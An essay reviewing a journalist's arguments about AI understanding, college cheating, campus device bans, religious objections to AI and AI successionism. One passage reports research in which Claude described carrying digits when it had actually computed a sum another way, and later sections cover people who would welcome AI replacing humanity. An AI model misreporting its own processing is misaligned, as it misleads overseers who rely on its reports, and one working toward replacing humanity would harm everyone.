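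Piper's main complaint is that Harper describes the base model and presents it as the finished product. To show the difference, she installed GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019, and typed "who was the president in 1880". An ordinary chatbot would name Rutherford B. Hayes. GPT-2 instead continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year", then described this imaginary president's election to Congress in 1887. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, it produced a story about a Mrs. Taylor who buried an old question among her documents. Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in AI comes from the training after the base model.

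Piper also argues from what the systems do. She asked Claude to find a base model that would run on her laptop, and it had one working within five minutes. In another window it was changing the code of a video game for her. When the game crashed, she told Claude there was a screenshot on her desktop, and it found the screenshot, read the error message and fixed the fault. She thinks that for most tasks on a computer, people will best predict Claude's behaviour by asking what a very smart and motivated human would do.

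One of Piper's readers gave the best short defence of Harper in the comments at The Argument. The reader argued that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that further training shifts the predictions while nearly all the information sits in the base model. GPT-2 is a poor test because it is tiny by modern standards, and when Piper compared it with Claude, she changed both the size of the model and the training after the base stage. GPT-3, a much larger base model from 2020, got 64% of the questions right on a standard trivia test with no tuning and no worked examples. The extra training OpenAI used to make GPT-3 follow instructions took less than 2% of the computing power of the original training. For models of that period, tuning mostly made existing knowledge easier to get at.

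That defence has held up less well than Piper's conclusion, because companies now put much more effort into reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Such training also matters for Bender's own theory. She and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, and needs some connection to what the words are about. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, segyges points out that they accepted partial connections. A model that learns from whether its programs run correctly has such a connection, at least for the meaning of code.

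### Where the two sides part

Scott Alexander thought Piper had described the extra training well, but he answered her commenters with a different argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he compares next-token prediction with evolution. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but people don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. Many neuroscientists also believe that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. He argues that in both cases, we can learn little about what goes on inside something from the process that built it.

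This refutes the inference that a model cannot think because engineers trained it to predict words, but it does not prove that models think. The analogy also omits a difference that Bender would insist on. A tiger causes what a person sees of it, while a model trained on text gets only what people have written about tigers. Alexander says he will address that objection elsewhere.

In March 2025, ten weeks before Harper's article, Anthropic published research on what happens inside Claude as it predicts text. The researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and found that the model activated the concept "rabbit" before it began the second line, then wrote the line to end in that word. When they suppressed the concept, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green". The model therefore planned ahead even though it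 wrote one token at a time, and Harper's description of the output doesn't rule out planning.

Alexander describes a later Anthropic study of how Claude knows where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model has to count the characters so far and compare the count with the line's width. It does this by representing the numbers as positions on curves in a six-dimensional space and rotating one curve against another. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* insists that humanity understands language models "perfectly well", since the programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a working one in 200 lines of code. But those lines describe how a model learns and runs, not what a large model has learned. Nobody programmed the curves into Claude, and researchers had to discover them by experiment.

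Harper's description of a machine that can only "mimic and mirror" is even harder to square with two results in mathematics, neither of which was in the training data. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning" reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

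If "understand" means being able to use an idea correctly in a new problem, Harper was wrong about "cannot" and "will not". But he could mean something else. *What Large Language Models Know* argues that even a model's correct statements are not knowledge, because knowledge requires a justified belief and a model relates words only to other words. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man who knows no Chinese but answers notes in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle said the man doesn't understand the answers, however good they are. Anthropic's findings don't settle this, because Searle could allow for a rulebook of any complexity.

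There is also evidence that models don't accurately describe their own processing. In the same March 2025 research, Claude added two numbers by estimating the sum roughly while separately calculating the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. A model's report that it has feelings is therefore poor evidence either way, and neither a proof in algebra nor a map of its inner workings shows whether it experiences anything.

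I think this last question is the one Harper's argument needs.

Someone who confides in an AI friend wants it to care about them, and a program that disproves conjectures may still care about nobody. Harper could have argued this without saying that the models aren't smart. He would also have had to be less certain, because the way a model produces text doesn't show whether it has experiences.

### Haverford's honour code

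In his writing on college, Harper sees a problem in how well language models do the work professors assign. He was hopeful at first. In October 2024 The Atlantic published his article *ChatGPT Doesn't Have to Ruin College*, which a blog reposted as *ChatGPT vs the Honor Code*. Harper had spent two days at Haverford, his old college near Philadelphia, and at neighbouring Bryn Mawr. Both have honour codes, under which students promise not to cheat and the college trusts them. Haverford students take exams without supervision and may even do so in their rooms.

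Harper talked with dozens of Haverford students, and none said AI cheating was a substantial problem there. Only one AI case had come before the student honour council in the past year. One historian said he didn't care about ChatGPT at all. At Bryn Mawr, a student who had transferred from the University of Pittsburgh was shocked by how few people cheated when it would have been so easy.

He concluded that the problem is "not primarily technological but cultural and economic". Students resist ChatGPT where the people around them value reading and writing, and where they have small classes, unhurried professors and a well-staffed writing centre. A single mother doing homework between shifts has none of that. Sarah Eaton, who studies plagiarism at the University of Calgary, called ChatGPT "a poor person's tutor". Harper used two wealthy schools to show that money alone isn't enough. Stanford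 had moved to end more than a century of unsupervised exams, and 65% of the students who answered a survey at Middlebury said they had broken the honour code.

The evidence from Haverford is weak. Students who are proud of their college have reason to tell a visiting alumnus that nobody cheats. A member of the honour council also told Harper that ChatGPT "makes it easy to lie", so a single case may mean only that the council could rarely prove cheating. The Middlebury survey asked a better question, because it asked students about their own conduct.

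Later events also weakened the case for honour codes. Harper had quoted a former president of the University of Virginia in praise of its code. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *How to Teach College in the Age of ChatGPT* (2025) reported that Siva Vaidhyanathan, a professor at Virginia, suspected students of using AI on an assignment about how the honour code should treat AI. In May 2026 the faculty of Princeton, which has about as much money and tradition as any university, voted to supervise all in-person exams after 133 years of trusting students, according to Hendrick's *The Death of the University Degree*.

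### A campus without Wi-Fi

By 11 September 2025, when The Atlantic published "The Question All Colleges Should Ask Themselves About AI", Harper had given up most of his optimism. He wrote that colleges had been testing whether chatbots and the liberal arts can coexist and that, with a few exceptions, they clearly "cannot." He started from the philosopher Megan Fritts's proposal to ban AI from humanities classrooms, which he found too timid.

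Harper wants small, selective private colleges to remove technology from the whole campus. They would ban smartphones and laptops, and replace Wi-Fi with cables to control where on campus students can go online. Students would write on digital typewriters that only process words. They would do computer work in designated labs and learn to use AI there, because Harper doesn't think ignorance of it is a virtue. The critical blog post *Are Humanists All Like This?* (2025) lists further measures, including requiring students to live on campus, expelling those who cheat with AI, and giving students with disabilities human helpers instead of AI.

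Harper's 2024 writing makes the plan look less eccentric. He had considered replacing essays with handwritten in-class exams, but decided that a literature course without long take-home essays is not a literature course. Anyone who wants to keep the long essay and be sure that a student wrote it has to control where the student writes. Removing Wi-Fi achieves nothing if students have phones, and even banning both achieves little if they go home at night to a laptop.

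The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who blogs as ayjay (2025), quoted the central proposal and added "Co-sign." Others were appalled. The professor who wrote *Are Humanists All Like This?* likes Harper's journalism but wondered whether this piece belonged in The Onion, and predicted lawsuits from students with disabilities and a 95% drop in applications. Rhodes College's *AI Mitigation Resources* calls campus-wide bans technically impracticable and contrary to academic freedom. Orzel, in *The Problem of the Bag of Words Is Not Evenly Distributed*, makes the same point about freedom more generally, arguing that professors who dislike a technology should keep it out of their own classes and leave their colleagues alone.

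Demian Hommel, a geographer at Oregon State University, wrote the fullest reply, in Faculty Focus. He says that if an assignment stops working as soon as a chatbot exists, the fault is in the assignment. He would grade drafts, records of decisions and oral explanations along with the finished paper, and have students disclose how they used AI. He also points out that some students need screen readers, captions or speech-to-text software to take part.

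The point about disability is the strongest of these objections, because a human helper gives a blind student much less independence than a laptop does. Hommel's charge that a ban leaves students ignorant of AI doesn't apply to Harper, who wants colleges to teach it in the labs. A student can get the drafts and the record of decisions from a chatbot as well as the essay. Oral exams are much harder to fake, but they take a lot of staff time, as Hommel accepts when he calls for smaller classes and more teachers. His position here is close to Harper's view in 2024 that the colleges coping best with AI were the ones that could afford to pay attention to their students.

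### What trials of AI and learning have found

Neither man offers much evidence about learning. "Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning", a 2025 paper by Hamsa Bastani of the Wharton School and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that withheld answers and gave hints written with teachers' help, and the rest with their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used books, while those who had used the version with hints did about as well as the book group.

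The 17% drop supports Harper's fear that students hand their thinking over to AI and learn less. The result for the hints supports Hommel because a better design removed the harm, though it produced no lasting benefit on the exam.

"The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring", a study of a US university by Liu and colleagues, gives Hommel less support. It covered the courses of 30 instructors and found that, among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. That drop would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. The tutor was built into the course, which is the kind of approved use that opponents of a ban recommend.

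The closest evidence on removing devices is older than ChatGPT. In 2017, the economists Susan Payne Carter, Kyle Greenberg and Michael Walker published the results of a trial at the military academy at West Point. Students in economics classes that allowed laptops and tablets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower on the final exam than students in classes that banned them. That is a good reason for a professor to ban laptops from a lecture, but the trial did not test removing them from dormitories, which no college seems to have tried.

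## Human dignity, replacement by AI and present harms (2026)

By the end of 2025 Harper was looking to religion for a way to talk about AI. He co-hosts the podcast *Time to Say Goodbye* with the journalist Jay Caspian Kang. According to PlayPodcasts' episode list, on 10 December they discussed Harper's theory about whether AI was the Antichrist with Matthew Sitman, who writes about religion and politics. A week later their guests included Leif Weatherby, a New York University professor who had just written a book on language models. Harper returned to both religion and Weatherby's ideas in *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI*, published in The Atlantic on 2 June 2026. In it he tries to say what is wrong with AI apart from the damage it does.

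### The word "sin"

Harper, who calls himself a not especially observant Presbyterian, finds the word "sin" in the title embarrassing to use, but he knows no other word strong enough for companies that market digital girlfriends to the young and heartsick or robot companions to the lonely and old. He also applies it to a billionaire who plans to sell intelligence as a utility, like water, after training it on work that Harper considers stolen.

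Harper says secular critics mostly discuss measurable harms, including environmental damage, racial bias in algorithms, autonomous weapons, warrantless surveillance and lost jobs. He calls these "arguably the most pressing issues presented by AI" and notes that governments can regulate them. He then asks readers to imagine that these problems had been solved, with workers better protected and nobody using AI for war, surveillance or "naked profit". Harper thinks AI would still unsettle traditional ideas of human dignity and threaten to take over the most interesting parts of people's lives and work.

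He seems right that the list is incomplete. A woman who loves translating novels would lose something if a machine did it better, even if she received a generous pension. But one could also call that loss a harm and ask her about it in a survey. It would take more than the thought experiment to show that only a word like "sin" can name what critics have left out.

Harper also argues that people cannot say what they have lost without some positive account of what a human being is, and he finds such accounts mainly in Christian writers. One is the Catholic social critic Ivan Illich, who wrote in *Deschooling Society* (1971) that people try to build an entirely man-made environment and then discover that they must keep remaking themselves to fit it. Illich wanted to abolish compulsory schooling, while Harper wants to save the liberal arts college, but the passage applies reasonably well to AI.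 An office worker who learns to phrase every thought so that a chatbot can process it, for example, is adapting to the tool.

The Presbyterian theologian Carl Trueman asks in *The Desecration of Man* whether "dehumanized" can mean anything if human nature is "an empty cipher". Harper's third main source is *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about AI, which had appeared shortly before. Leo describes a "paradox of material progress and anthropological regression", in which people have more but live less like human beings. He also warns against putting burdens on the most vulnerable for the sake of "a supposed optimization of the species", a phrase that would also fit the eugenicists in Harper's earlier work. Harper says Christianity can object to all this because it holds that humans are made in the image of their creator and exist to love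 God and one another and to care for the Earth.

An essayist for the Social Science Research Council found less in the encyclical than Harper did, and thought Leo could have reflected more deeply on what it means to be human, beyond telling people to embrace their imperfections. Harper had turned to Leo for that reflection. In *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, Schneider (2026) thinks a central purpose of the letter is to counter the secular visions of apocalypse that have spread in AI culture. Harper doesn't take up that theme, though it would have suited his 2024 essay on extinction panics.

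### Remainder humanism

Weatherby's term "remainder humanism", from his book *Language Machines* (2025), means defining the human only as whatever machines cannot yet do. Chess once seemed to require a human mind. After a computer beat the world champion in 1997, people pointed to Go instead, and later to writing, which left them with fewer abilities to claim as uniquely human each time. Harper thinks many secular humanists are in this position.

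A year earlier, Harper had himself relied on a claim about what machines can't do, arguing in a June 2025 article that language models cannot understand anything. In 2026 he no longer needs that claim, because if people owe their worth to something beyond this world, a machine's abilities are "in some sense irrelevant". This position is much safer, since no new model can refute it. Harper doesn't mention that his argument has changed. He also takes only the diagnosis from Weatherby, who wants people to study language as a cultural system that machines can now produce. Weatherby doesn't propose a return to the idea that people are made in the image of God.

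But if abilities are irrelevant to human dignity, it is hard to see why a very able machine should unsettle it. Some Christians say that it doesn't. In *Zero-Sum Anthropology*, Mattson writes that neither a smart chimpanzee nor a smart computer threatens his dignity as a bearer of God's image. Jonathan Barlow, who has a doctorate in historical theology, makes the case at length in Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*. He describes a contest in May 2026 in which an intern at the robotics company Figure AI sorted 12,924 packages in ten hours, 192 more than the company's humanoid robot. Barlow thinks that anyone who takes comfort from this result has already made the mistake of measuring people and machines on the same scale. He points out that Christians believe angels can reason and speak, yet also believe that God became a human and not an angel.

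Barlow concludes that Christians can receive AI as a gift and use it, provided they don't worship it. Theopolis Institute's *Becoming What We Make* welcomes his essay and accuses Christians of their own retreat when they insist that any ability that threatens human uniqueness must be demonic.

Harper and Barlow start from the same doctrine and reach nearly opposite conclusions, so the doctrine alone can't make AI sinful. Harper could answer that a machine never lowers anyone's worth but can tempt people to act as if someone had none. A family that buys a robot so that it can stop visiting a grandmother has wronged her, however capable the robot is. This answer repairs the argument, but it attributes the sin to the people who sell and use the technology rather than to the technology itself.

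### Whose sin

*AI Is Not the Sin. It Is What Sin Optimizes Through (2026)*, an anonymous blogger's direct reply to Harper dated the same day as his essay, accepts his word "sin" but disputes applying it to AI. AI does not sell digital girlfriends to lonely young men, the blogger writes: "Capital does, through AI." The blogger also argues that a society that uses robots to abandon its old people more cheaply was already willing to abandon them. The blogger considers some uses of AI good, such as recovering buried sources, preserving endangered languages and helping disabled people. The harmful uses are those that make unusual writing familiar, until odd and original work can reach an audience only through a machine's summary.

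Harper's examples are open to this reply, since the wrongdoer in each is a company or a billionaire. His thought experiment partly answers it by removing the profit motive. If it still seems wrong for a charity to give free robot companions to people in care homes whom nobody visits, then commerce can't be the only problem. Many people would find it at least sad, though perhaps because of the missing visitors rather than the robot.

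If the blogger is right, governments should regulate business models and leave the technology alone. Gregory Conti's view, in Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, is closer to Harper's. He calls generative AI "a moral and cosmological cataclysm", and would limit the spread of human-like systems that compete with authors and artists, and end the pursuit of superintelligence. Harper proposes no such measures in his essay.

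### Dignity without God

Harper asks his readers to accept that humans have "some kind of universal nature or essence", though he doesn't ask them to become religious. He warns that secular humanism may fail to defend human dignity against AI if its reasons for doing so aren't as deep as Christianity's.

*Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, rejects the choice between Catholic doctrine and the view that humans are just machines, and draws on the philosopher Cora Diamond. In "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978), Diamond observed that refusing to eat the dead, like giving a baby a name, is part of regarding someone as a human being. People don't base the refusal on some valuable ability that the dead have. A newborn or a person with advanced dementia can do far less than ChatGPT, but hardly anyone, religious or not, concludes that the chatbot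 has the stronger claim to care.

Diamond therefore offers what Harper says secular thinkers struggle to find, a basis for dignity that doesn't shrink as machines improve. Harper could object that she describes how people regard each other without proving that they must, or that secular humanists still depend on ideas inherited from Christianity. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* calls it a commonplace that modern humanism is often the image-of-God doctrine in secular form. But an idea's origins don't settle whether it is sound. The same objection applies to citing eugenics against existential-risk research. People have also defended dignity together in the past without agreeing on its basis. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain liked to recall that in the 1940s, on condition that nobody asked them why, people with violently opposed ideologies agreed on a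 list of human rights.

### Who wants a successor species

Such an agreement fails if someone refuses to sign, and Harper thinks some powerful people have refused. He writes that many of Silicon Valley's leaders are trying to create "a digital successor species" because they believe humanity's evolutionary destiny is to produce a higher form of intelligence. Harper does not name anyone who holds this view, known as AI successionism.

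Some people openly hold this view. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a former senior scientist at Google DeepMind, said in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, runs symposia on the "Worthy Successor", his term for an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it take over from humanity. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes the one he held in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025. *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) covers another, held that September at the New York Academy of Sciences, where the reporter met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said he could accept human extinction because the human spirit would live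 on in models trained on human text.

But attending the symposium didn't mean endorsing its theme. The former congressman Brad Carson went to argue that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed. Some of them wanted humans to merge with machines rather than be replaced by them. The investor Marc Andreessen has listed champions of faster AI development, some of whom feel no loyalty to biological life, as his "patron saints", but he wrote in 2023 that people own and control AI like any other technology. Sam Altman comes closer to Harper's description. In a 2017 blog post, he guessed that humans would either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away, or merge with it, and he preferred the merger.

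Peter Thiel is a poor example of someone who wants AI to replace humanity, though he is the critics' favorite. In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. According to the transcript in Heer's *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (2025), Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said "Yes" and added that he would like to "radically solve these problems", which include death. Thiel wants technology to make people immortal, but he told Douthat that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program. Torres is hostile to Thiel but finds no sign that he wants autonomous AI to replace humanity.

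Harper's charge is therefore true of some influential people, but he hasn't shown that it is true of many leaders. Torres calls the desire for human extinction close to mainstream in Silicon Valley, partly by counting Eliezer Yudkowsky among those who hold it. Yudkowsky has said he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to fill the universe with godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun. But he also thinks nobody knows how to build such beings, and he campaigns to stop companies from trying.

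Torres usefully distinguishes the end of our species from its end without successors. Someone who fears only the second can sincerely promise to prevent "human extinction" and still welcome a world without humans.

Most people who warn of extinction from AI also fear the loss of human dignity, and want to prevent the replacement that Sutton would accept. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The statement lists the loss of human dignity and possible human extinction among its concerns. Harper's natural allies against replacement therefore include people whose fears he analysed as a panic in 2024.

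### Present harms and speculative catastrophe

In his 2024 interview with Illing, Harper said that AI would harm the poor by taking their jobs, while elites worried about extinction. His podcast has continued to cover such harms. In March 2026 he and Kang talked with the artist Molly Crabapple about fighting AI companies' use of her illustrations, and in May they did an episode on data centres. But in the June essay he finds the list of concrete harms incomplete as well. He still calls those harms pressing, but thinks the question of what humans are is more basic. His list doesn't include accidental extinction, which he asked governments in 2024 to treat as an urgent priority.

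Many critics of the industry go beyond what Harper told Illing and say that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms", published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then asked how much various risks worried them.

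The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms, whatever they had read. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that a new fear must displace an old one. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, because participants read a few headlines and answered straight away.

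Harper's own claim mostly holds up, since he was comparing what elites fear with what the poor stand to lose. Testing that would require looking at where donors send their money and how legislators spend their time, which a survey of the public doesn't measure. The survey does suggest that ordinary people already rank these dangers much as he did in 2024. Still, extinction would kill the poor too, so they have as much reason as anyone to want it prevented.

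Harper does not seem to have written about the renewed argument over extinction that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more senior people had given much the same warning as Coxon at least four times since 2023, and attributes the different response this time to the warning's reach and the political moment. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Harper could endorse that charge about how companies treat people without deciding how likely extinction is.
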